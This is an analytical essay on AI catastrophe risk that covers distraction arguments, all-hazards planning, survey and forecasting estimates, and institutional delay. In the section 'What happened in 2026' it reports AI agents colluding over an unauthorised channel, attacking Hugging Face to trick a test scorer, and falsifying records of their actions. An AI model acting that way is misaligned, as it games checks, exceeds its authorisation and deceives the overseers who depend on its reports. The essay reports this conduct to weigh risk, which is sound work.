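Some critics think warnings about extinction worsen present harms by drawing attention away from them. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls this talk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as public opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) is milder, accepting that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but arguing that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first.

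A company can profit from a true warning, so the companies' motives don't settle whether the danger is real. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have long careers in academic research, also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Lennard's argument depends on whether the executives' warnings distract people, which researchers can test, rather than on what the executives believe.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed different groups headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, then asked how worried people were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group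 worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments to support a broader claim that people who start to worry about one danger from AI usually don't worry less about the others.

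The experiments are strong evidence about what people think after reading a few headlines, but weaker evidence about what governments do. Participants could be very worried about everything because they didn't have to choose between dangers, whereas a minister with one slot in the legislative timetable has to leave something out. A closer test would be to ask people to divide a fixed budget between AI dangers, or to measure how much time legislators gave to biased algorithms before and after the 2023 statement.

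Campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms, even if they mainly fear extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that campaigns about existential risk had not led to sustained public action. Warnings about extinction can still reach a huge audience. The News International reported in September 2026 that a post by a researcher who had quit over the danger of extinction received 156 million views, though views don't show sustained action. Concern about one danger may also produce laws that do nothing about another. For instance, a rule limiting how long children can use chatbots would not require anyone to test whether an AI system can escape its developer's control.

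Audits, transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers can uncover both biased hiring systems and systems that evade their monitors. Kapoor and Narayanan list these measures among those that people agree on whether or not they see AI as a normal technology, but wrote in May 2026 that they had not yet seen concrete federal action on them.

### Preparing for what disasters share

A hospital that loses electricity needs a generator whether a storm, a hacker or a missile cut the supply. All-hazards planning means preparing for effects like this that different disasters share, and the British register is partly meant to support it. It usually includes backup power, stocks of food and medicine, radios that work when phone networks fail, and responders who have trained together.

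In 2005, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 30 of the 36 capabilities on a federal list for emergency responders applied to terrorist attacks as well as to natural disasters and accidents. Yet 12 of the government's 15 planning scenarios involved terrorist attacks, which shows that planning described as "all-hazards" can still focus mainly on attacks.

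Equipment that seems useful in any disaster can also fail in a particular one. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, Bellevue Hospital had backup generators on its thirteenth floor, but their fuel pumps were in the basement. The basement flooded, and people had to carry fuel up the stairs. The generators would probably have kept working through a cyberattack on the grid. Planners therefore still need to imagine specific disasters, at least to find out where their general preparations would fail.

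Robust decision-making is a more formal way to choose such measures. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it for decisions under deep uncertainty. Instead of predicting the future and then choosing the best plan for it, analysts look for a plan that does acceptably well across many futures. They work in a loop:

1. Officials list their goals, their options and the things they can't predict.
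2. A computer model tries each option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. Analysts look for the conditions that make an option fail.
4. Officials improve the option, or decide that those conditions are too unlikely to worry about, and test it again.

A water agency east of Los Angeles used the method to test its long-term plan. The plan did badly mainly when the climate became much drier, imported supplies shrank and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. Managers could then compare safeguards, such as using water more efficiently, without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

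The invented example below compares three measures that cost the same. The percentages are the share of deaths each would prevent.

| Measure | Flood (1,000 deaths) | Cyberattack on the grid (10,000 deaths) | Pandemic (1 million deaths) | Loss of control of AI (100 million deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup power and radios | 30% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Vaccine stockpile | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
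| Testing AI models | 0% | 15% | 5% | 30% |

If officials take an all-hazards approach and want the measure that prevents at least 10% of deaths in the most disasters, they should choose backup power, which does so in three of the four.

Analysts also measure regret, which is how much worse an option does than the best alternative in the same disaster. Backup power's largest regret is 25 million deaths, because it would prevent 5 million deaths from loss of control, while testing would prevent 30 million. The stockpile's largest regret is 30 million deaths. Testing's largest regret is 350,000 deaths, in a pandemic, so it is by far the best option by this measure.

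The stockpile wins if officials maximise expected lives saved and think loss of control is very unlikely. Suppose that over the period a flood is certain, a grid attack has a 5% chance and a pandemic has a 10% chance. Without counting loss of control, the expected lives saved are:

- backup power and radios: 300 + 250 + 10,000 = 10,550
- vaccine stockpile: 40,000
- testing AI models: 75 + 5,000 = 5,075

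Testing would need to save another 34,925 expected lives to match the stockpile, which it would do if the chance of losing control of AI were about 1 in 860 (34,925 ÷ 30 million). Officials can then ask whether the chance is above or below that level, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure. But they would still have disputes about AI to resolve, because the choice also depends on whether the table includes loss of control, how many people it might kill, and whether testing would prevent 30% of those deaths.

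Narayanan and Kapoor's policy proposals follow a similar logic. They recommend measures that should help whether AI turns out to be normal or potentially uncontrollable, including early warning systems, more technical experts in government, and rules for reporting accidents. More cautiously, they also recommend promoting competition and making powerful models widely available. They acknowledge that these two measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and that governments should be ready to change course. Changing course would do little about a model that anyone can already download, because a government can't recall the copies.

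*Radical Optionality* makes a related case for building government institutions that would suit a broad range of AI futures. It assumes a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, and deep uncertainty about what that would involve. Hiring people who understand AI is easy to reverse and, under those assumptions, useful in almost every future, while a detailed rule written today might suit only one.

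### Which AI disasters general preparation covers

General preparation is most useful when AI causes a familiar kind of emergency. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand at substations. In 2023, attackers linked to Iran disabled a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff also changed to manual operation. The same skills would help if AI had found the weakness or carried out the attack.

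If a terrorist releases an engineered pathogen, hospitals need protective equipment and laboratories need to identify the disease, whether or not the terrorist used AI to design it. Kapoor and Narayanan also want sellers of synthetic DNA to check orders more carefully and governments to track dangerous materials, because an attacker with expert advice from AI would still have to obtain the ingredients and make the weapon.

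These preparations have limits even in familiar emergencies. American hospitals typically plan for 96 hours without outside supplies, but a grid failure could last for weeks. Towns often rely on help from their neighbours, which would not work if AI agents attacked hundreds of towns at once. Manual operation also requires staff who know how to do it. A water company that automates its plant and dismisses its experienced operators may save money each year, but it may then be unable to run the plant by hand in an emergency.

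Loss of control is harder to plan for. RAND's researchers entered "not applicable" for response and recovery. That is too broad for a cyberattack on a power station, which has a recognisable aftermath and known repairs, but it seems right for an AI system that spreads to many data centres and resists removal. Responders would need to know how to find the copies, disconnect the machines and keep essential services running without them, which preparing for floods doesn't teach.

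Food reserves and refuges could help survivors rebuild after a catastrophe, but not if everyone died or an AI system took lasting control and stopped people from rebuilding. The only protection against those outcomes is prevention, which depends on the danger. For example, a telescope can find an asteroid in time to deflect it, but it can't show whether an AI system will obey an instruction to shut down.

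## Can the chance of an AI catastrophe be estimated well enough to rank it?

Prevention that works against only one danger is harder to justify than something useful in many disasters, such as a hospital generator, because its value depends on how likely that one danger is. No geological record shows that AI catastrophe is rare, as one does for large asteroid strikes and supervolcanic eruptions, yet planners often describe all three as "low-probability, high-impact" risks. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 run from 0.01% to more than 20%. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, but much of it comes from people answering different questions.

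### What the highest figures measure

The highest figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Queensland and the research group MIT FutureTech. The researchers questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no new safety measures and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

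| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, through misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI concentrating power in a few hands | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition leading to unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |

With no new measures, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. At the US Transportation Department's value of $14.2 million per life, a million deaths would be a loss of $14.2 trillion, 142 times the financial threshold. Hurricanes Katrina, Harvey and Ian each did more than $100 billion of damage,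 but few people would rank any of them with a nuclear war.

The experts gave one estimate for every kind of harm combined, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% concerns deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) made this harder to see by opening with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". A large enough financial loss would also have counted.

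Saeri and colleagues warn against adding the risks together, because the risks are probably correlated and they never asked for a combined figure. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under two risk headings. If the headings mostly describe the same few disasters, the combined chance might be not much above 21.5%.

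The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows how much the definition matters, because the institute asked one panel about two sizes of disaster in May and June 2026. The smaller was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 if it comes at all, which implies roughly 16% by 2031. The larger was a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert's answer depended on how quickly AI improves:

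| Progress in AI up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

So "low-probability" fairly describes an AI disaster that kills 800 million people before 2030, but not one on the scale of a bad hurricane or a plane crash. Over a lifetime, the label is doubtful even for the larger disaster if AI progress is rapid. With rapid progress, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe that size this century to AI, and the rest to nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes. With slow progress, AI's share is about 30%.

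### Who answers, and how researchers ask

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a Harvard event on the subject put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at around 50% before it began. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% in answer to a similar question. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in between, but people who attend an event about AI extinction risk are also probably more worried about it than most.

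Saeri and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. They could track replies for 826 of the people they invited, and 20% of those completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people answered for each risk. People who have spent years on a danger may also be unusually alarmed by it. The researchers acknowledge these biases and say that their figures describe what experts believe, not how often catastrophes happen.

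They also report averages, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, and a few very high answers raise an average much more than a median. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5% but the average was 16.2%. Two officials could therefore use the same answers and report figures that differ by a factor of about three.

The format of the question can matter even more. In a survey of American college graduates, the median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2% when people answered in percentages. When researchers instead gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Most of these people had probably never thought about the question, and specialists' answers should depend less on the format. But nobody has shown how much less, and the usual practice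 of asking for percentages may push up specialists' answers too.

### Experts against superforecasters

Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by making people explain their answers and rewarding good ones. The best-known on this subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were roughly half subject experts and half "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. From June to October, they wrote forecasts and argued in teams, and they could earn money by changing other people's minds.

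In the medians below, as in the 2026 panel, "catastrophe" means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups differed most on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so the answers may partly reflect how dangerous a person thinks the world is in general.

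Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the lack of movement arose because people looked for evidence that supported their existing views, and did so more when no result would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

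Selection affected the tournament too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out. But the superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. They could often start those forecasts from how frequently similar things had happened before, which they can't do for an AI catastrophe.

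The most useful result for a government may be how participants would divide resources among the risks. Asked to allocate an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share, although the experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. Asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers, the superforecasters ultimately gave the most to nuclear war. They considered nuclear war more likely to kill a tenth of humanity, but apparently thought an extra dollar would do more good if spent on AI risk, because it was neglected.

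### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

By September 2025, the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the largest errors on AI were all underestimates of progress. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

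The data don't show that the experts are also more likely to be right about catastrophe. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was unrelated to forecasters' views on long-term risk. Individual participants in both groups did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change.

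Still, the errors weaken one reason for the superforecasters' low figures. Their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled, to 1%, when they were told to assume that AI would match human abilities by 2070. So their optimism depended partly on expecting slow progress, and progress was faster than they expected. The rest of the gap reflects disagreement about whether very capable AI would be dangerous, and a mathematics medal provides little evidence about that.

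### Multiplying the steps

Surveys and tournaments collect judgements without necessarily showing how people reached them. Another method breaks a catastrophe into steps, estimates the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiplies. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in 2021 for a scenario in which AI systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070:

1. Highly capable AI agents become possible and affordable: 65%.
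2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive: 40%.
4. Some of the unsafe systems seek power in very damaging ways: 65%.
5. Humanity permanently loses power as a result: 40%.
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is 5.1%, but raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence that the third step should be 40% rather than 50%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to above 10%.

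The method has a good record where engineers can measure the steps, such as how often a pump or valve fails, but even then it can mislead. In 1975, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 years in total, and five had suffered serious core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one every 2,900 years, seven times the estimated rate. The comparison is slightly unfair because the study covered only two American plants. But the study also failed to anticipate some causes, which is a typical problem because a chain of steps covers only the routes to disaster that somebody thought of. Carlsmith's chain, for instance, leaves out terrorists who misuse AI.

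Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters most for very small probabilities. A calculated risk is really the risk if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a calculation gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is wrong, and the disaster would have a one-in-a-thousand chance if it is. Then:

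- risk if the calculation is sound: 0.999 × 0.000000001, or about 1 in a billion
- risk from the calculation being wrong: 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a million

The second figure is a thousand times the first, so the reassuring calculation hardly affects the answer. The same reasoning changes a high estimate much less. If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and there is a 90% chance that their argument is worthless, the risk is still at least 1%. Doubts about the experts' reasoning therefore justify lowering their figures, but not treating the risk as zero.

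The lack of a catastrophe so far is not very reassuring either, because the record is too short to rule out much. ChatGPT has been public for four years. Even if the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe had been 53%, there would have been a 5% chance of getting through four years without one (0.47⁴). By the same standard, the 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war rule out a constant yearly risk above about 3.6%. AI has also changed so quickly that the early years are weak evidence about the risk today.

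### What happened in 2026

The Delphi study and the 2026 panel collected their answers before the best-documented case of AI agents acting together against their developer's wishes. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour, examined about 1,300 records of what OpenAI's agents did between 7 and 13 July, the week of the Hugging Face break-in.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat in a test of hacking skill. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some tried to falsify records of their own actions, although the investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed to want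 to deceive people.

This adds important evidence on loss of control because it is a real case rather than a contrived laboratory example. Nobody asked the agents to attack an outside company, and no thief or terrorist was using them. They worked together for days and got past barriers that OpenAI had set up.

But cheating on a test is a narrow aim. The investigators reported no attempt to gain lasting power or to hurt anyone, and the harm was far below any threshold for catastrophe. The agents had also been working on hacking tasks, which makes an attack more likely than if they had been doing accounting. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the break-in went, so it can't show whether the company could have reliably stopped the agents.

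Carlsmith's steps help show how much a case like this should change an estimate. If it persuaded someone to raise the fourth step, on damaging behaviour, from 65% to 90%, the total would rise from 5.1% to 7.1%. If recent progress also persuaded them to raise the first step to 95%, the total would be 10.4%, double the original figure. People who disagree about the third and fifth steps would still reach very different totals, because the incident provides little evidence about whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, or whether people could regain control from far more capable systems.

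The evidence on capability is stronger. The AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security, and the institute had not planted a way in. In April, the institute had reported the first success by any model against a much easier network. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the July incident, never solved the harder network.

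The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's quickest run took just over five hours and cost about $50 in computing. The result shows that an attacker with unrestricted access to such a model could do a great deal cheaply, but not how often the model would succeed against a company that defends its network, or whether it would ever attack without being told to.

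The July incident shows that some AI agents will attack a real target without being asked, and the December test shows that newer models are better at breaking in. Together, they make a serious AI-driven cyberattack more plausible. Such an attack was already one of the most common causes that the 2026 panel expected for a smaller disaster. Killing a tenth of humanity would take far more than that, and the two results provide little evidence about whether it could happen.

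### Where the estimates fall on the British scale

The British register puts a 10% chance over five years in band 4, its second-highest likelihood band, which also includes a pandemic. Most of the surveys cover a period close to five years, so their answers can go on the same scale.

| Estimate | What counts as a catastrophe | Chance | UK likelihood band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, dangerous capabilities | A million deaths, $100 billion or equivalent | 21.5% by 2030 | 4 |
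| Delphi experts, misalignment, with practical measures | The same | 9% by 2030 | 4 |
| 2026 panel, smaller disaster | 50 deaths or $100 billion | About 16% by 2031 | 4 |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | A tenth of humanity dies | 1% by 2030 | Between 2 and 3 |
| 2022 tournament, experts | The same | 0.35% by 2030 | 2 |
| 2026 panel, slow progress | The same | 0.08% by 2030 | 1 |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | The same | 0.01% by 2030 | 1 |

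The estimates that count a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe are all in band 4, and those that require hundreds of millions of deaths are all at 1% or below. Officials could therefore rank AI more easily once they decided which disaster they meant. They would also have to consider where the harm occurs, because they mainly score harm in Britain. If a $100 billion loss fell on countries in proportion to their economies, Britain's share would be about $3 billion, only a level 4 impact. A million deaths spread evenly across the world's population would include about 8,000 in Britain, enough for level 5.

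Officials have reasonable grounds for not copying the 10% figure into the register. The surveys cover broad categories such as "dangerous capabilities", while the register needs a particular event, with a cause, a place and a number of casualties. Because the register assesses malicious threats over a shorter period, it could also put a terrorist attack using AI in a lower band than an equally likely accident. In a government document, an average of volunteers' answers would look more reliable than it is. If ministers had to defend the figure, they could not point to records as they can for floods.

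Disagreement among experts is a weaker excuse for not scoring loss of control, because British officials score the risk of a nuclear miscalculation even though estimates for nuclear war also vary enormously. Officials have a scenario for nuclear war that everybody can picture, but they lack one for loss of control. The July incident could be a starting point, as the global IT outage of 2024 was for the register's entry on digital failure. It came too late for the 2026 register, which was published on 14 July, the day after the end of the week that METR and Redwood examined.

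### Evidence that would narrow the range

The easiest improvement would be to design better surveys. Researchers could ask about deaths separately from financial losses, request one figure for all AI risks combined, and choose experts at random instead of inviting volunteers. They could also put the question in both percentages and odds to see how much the format changes experts' answers. These changes would remove disagreements that come only from the wording, but they would not make the answers accurate.

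Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a method called conditional trees for finding questions whose answers would change people's estimates a lot. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and thinks there is a 20% chance that, within two years, an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and resist removal for a month. If that happened, they would raise their estimate to 15%, and if it didn't, they would lower it to 2.5%. The weighted average is still 5% (0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5). A question that would move them only to 6% or 4.75% is hardly worth following. If experts and superforecasters named such events in advance, they would find it harder to explain away the result.

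Officials could also collect the figures needed to calculate incident rates. Seven hundred agents joining an attack implies a much higher rate if OpenAI ran 1,300 similar agents that month than if it ran ten million. Airlines and nuclear plants report near misses, which are common enough to count, and engineers use them to estimate the chance of rarer accidents. If developers reported how many agents they ran and how many broke out of their limits, researchers could see whether the rate was rising or falling as models became more capable. A falling rate over several generations would be a good reason to lower estimates of the chance of catastrophe, unless the models were simply getting better at hiding their behavior.

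Tests could fill other gaps. The AI Security Institute could repeat its network test with safeguards on and a security team defending the network. Developers could hold drills in which staff try to shut down a large group of AI agents told to resist, while inspectors time them.

More of the tournament's forecasts can be scored in 2030, and the results may show whether forecasters who were accurate over eight years hold different views on catastrophe from those who were not. But experiments can test only systems that people can still switch off. Such evidence will probably narrow the range of estimates for a $100 billion disaster well before it narrows the range for human extinction, because Carlsmith's fifth step is the hardest to test without taking the risk itself.

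## Why government departments put off long-horizon threats

Government departments might not act on a better estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. In July 2004, American emergency planners spent a week rehearsing for "Hurricane Pam", a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans and trapped many residents. Uncertainty about the danger had not stopped officials from planning for it, but they then postponed some of the follow-up work for lack of money. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005 and killed about 1,400 people.

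Researchers offer five main explanations for delays like this. Voters may not reward prevention, departments may stick to the missions they already have, and people may neglect threats they can't remember. Governments may also leave protection to other countries or later generations, and sometimes waiting is sensible. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, publicity won't help much if no department is responsible for the threat.

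### Voters reward relief more than prevention

Politicians who want to be re-elected have a reason to neglect levees. People who need money after a flood thank the president who sends it, but few people notice when a levee prevents a flood.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether the president's party did better in a county when federal spending there on disaster relief or preparedness went up. They used records from more than 3,000 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election, so a county that always floods, or always votes Republican, doesn't distort the result.

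Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth, using the damage that counties later suffered:

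- A 1% rise in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles cost about $6.7 million.
- Damage in the next cycle was 0.105% lower as a result, a saving of about $49.4 million.
- Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle (49.4 ÷ 6.7).
- Adding later cycles, and allowing for interest and for wear on things like levees, brings the total to about $15.

The often-quoted $15 figure is imprecise. The margin of error in the damage estimate alone puts it anywhere from about $3 to $27. It is also an average over projects officials chose to fund, which were probably the most urgent ones, so the next dollar would return less. Even a return of $3 per dollar would make the low spending look like a mistake.

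The two researchers then examined why voters ignored preparedness. Voters did not reward projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term, so the reason was not simply that a later president got the credit. They did not reward unusually large projects either. They rewarded relief spending only when it went straight to individuals, such as compensation for farmers who had lost crops, and not when it went to whole communities, such as money for clearing debris. Voters may simply prefer money in their own hands to shared benefits, whether before a disaster or after it, and research on keeping AI systems under control gives them no such payments.

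In surveys, however, many voters say they support spending on preventing disasters or preparing for them. The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. More than 60% supported spending between $2 million and $14 million on a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. Bechtel and Mannino set out to explain why the public opposes such spending, but in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short interpret the same answers as support for it.

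In national surveys, Gilens and colleagues found that a large majority wanted more spending on disaster prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also favoured imaginary candidates who spent on prevention over those who spent on relief. People answering a survey don't have to pay the taxes they endorse, but the researchers also checked real ballot measures on disaster prevention and found them just as likely to pass as measures on other subjects.

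Both sets of findings can be right if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Television crews film rescues rather than drainage work. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention, and the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes the same assumption. A politician who believes this has little reason to publicize prevention, so voters may not learn who deserves credit for it.

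The remedy depends on whether voters would reward prevention if they knew about it. If they would, governments should publicise it and put more prevention measures on the ballot. If not, governments should protect its funding from yearly politics, as the Netherlands has done with its Delta Fund for flood defence.

An explanation based on elections also implies that governments without competitive elections should prepare better. The Soviet Union had no such elections, but it failed to act on a known danger in its nuclear reactors. In 1983, engineers testing a new reactor in Lithuania found that inserting its control rods could briefly raise its power instead of lowering it. Officials did not correct the fault in other reactors of the same type, and it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl three years later. This is only one case, but pressure from voters can't explain why officials left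 the fault in place.

### Departments serve the missions they already have

A department's staff, skills and budget suit the work it has been doing. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in the 1960s that officials start from last year's budget and debate small changes, rather than comparing every possible use of money afresh each year. Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky (1966) found that simple rules based on earlier figures closely predicted what Congress gave most of the 56 agencies they studied. Such rules put work on new threats at a disadvantage because it starts with almost no money. If the $28 million proposed for CAISI, the federal unit that tests AI systems, grew by 3% a year, it would take 78 years to reach $280 million.

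Some threats also don't clearly belong to any one department. If AI agents spread through hospital computers, the problem would concern health, technology, police and intelligence officials, and each group could reasonably assume that another was in charge. Rules written for familiar emergencies can also fail to cover other threats. Many American relief programmes become available only after the president declares a disaster. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Turning the Heat Up On Disaster Policy*, no president has ever declared one for a heatwave, despite several requests.

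Even a department responsible for a threat may set it aside when something more urgent comes up. Healy and Malhotra report that federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to 53 cents in the three years before the 2004 election. They attribute the fall to the new focus on terrorism after September 2001. Hurricanes had not become less likely, and Katrina struck in 2005.

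In *Warnings*, the former National Security Council officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy examine such failures through the people who raised the alarm. They call these people Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. One was the geologist Yukinobu Okamura, who told a Japanese government panel in 2009 that the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant had overlooked evidence of a huge tsunami in 869. The company's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. Managers asked for more research, and a wave of about that height hit the plant in March 2011.

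From cases like these, Clarke and Eddy drew up a "Cassandra coefficient", a set of 24 factors for spotting warnings that officials are likely to dismiss wrongly. Garber lists several of them:

- The event has never happened before.
- Responsibility is spread among several decision-makers.
- Too many other matters compete for attention.
- The decision-makers lack the expertise to understand the data.
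- The person giving the warning is abrasive.
- Other scientists hesitate to speak before the data are complete.

Clarke and Eddy offer these as aids to an analyst's judgement, not as a formula. Most describe the organisation receiving the warning or the people involved, and have little to do with the strength of the evidence.

*Predictable Surprises* (2004), by Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, describes a related pattern in disasters that surprise leaders who had all the information they needed to foresee them. Typically, the problem grows slowly, fixing it costs money now, and the benefit, a disaster avoided, goes unseen. A small group also gains from leaving things as they are. The book's main example is American airport security before September 2001. Government auditors had warned for years that passenger screening was weak, but the airlines paid for it and lobbied against expensive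 improvements. The failure was partly political, because even better-organised officials would still have had to overcome the airlines' opposition.

Both books are limited because they start with disasters that happened and look back for the warnings. Few researchers study the warnings that proved false. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings and only ten are right. Abrasive experts give nine of the ten correct warnings and 495 of the 990 false ones. Someone who studies only the disasters will find an abrasive expert in 90% of them. But if an official listens to every abrasive expert, only 1.8% of the warnings they hear will be right, compared with 1% of all warnings.

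In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. He would have scored well on the coefficient, because he was a respected scientist warning of something unprecedented that no single department could have handled. Famine on that scale never came, largely because harvests grew quickly. Acting on the alarm could also do great harm. Fear of overpopulation helped to drive a campaign in which Indian officials sterilised more than six million people in 1976 alone, many of them under pressure.

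Departments can also change faster than this account suggests. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security 14 months after the September 11 attacks. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 without waiting for a disaster. The plan for CAISI would more than double its budget in a year. In each case, political leaders had decided that somebody should be responsible for the problem, which is also the remedy this explanation implies.

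### People neglect what they cannot recall

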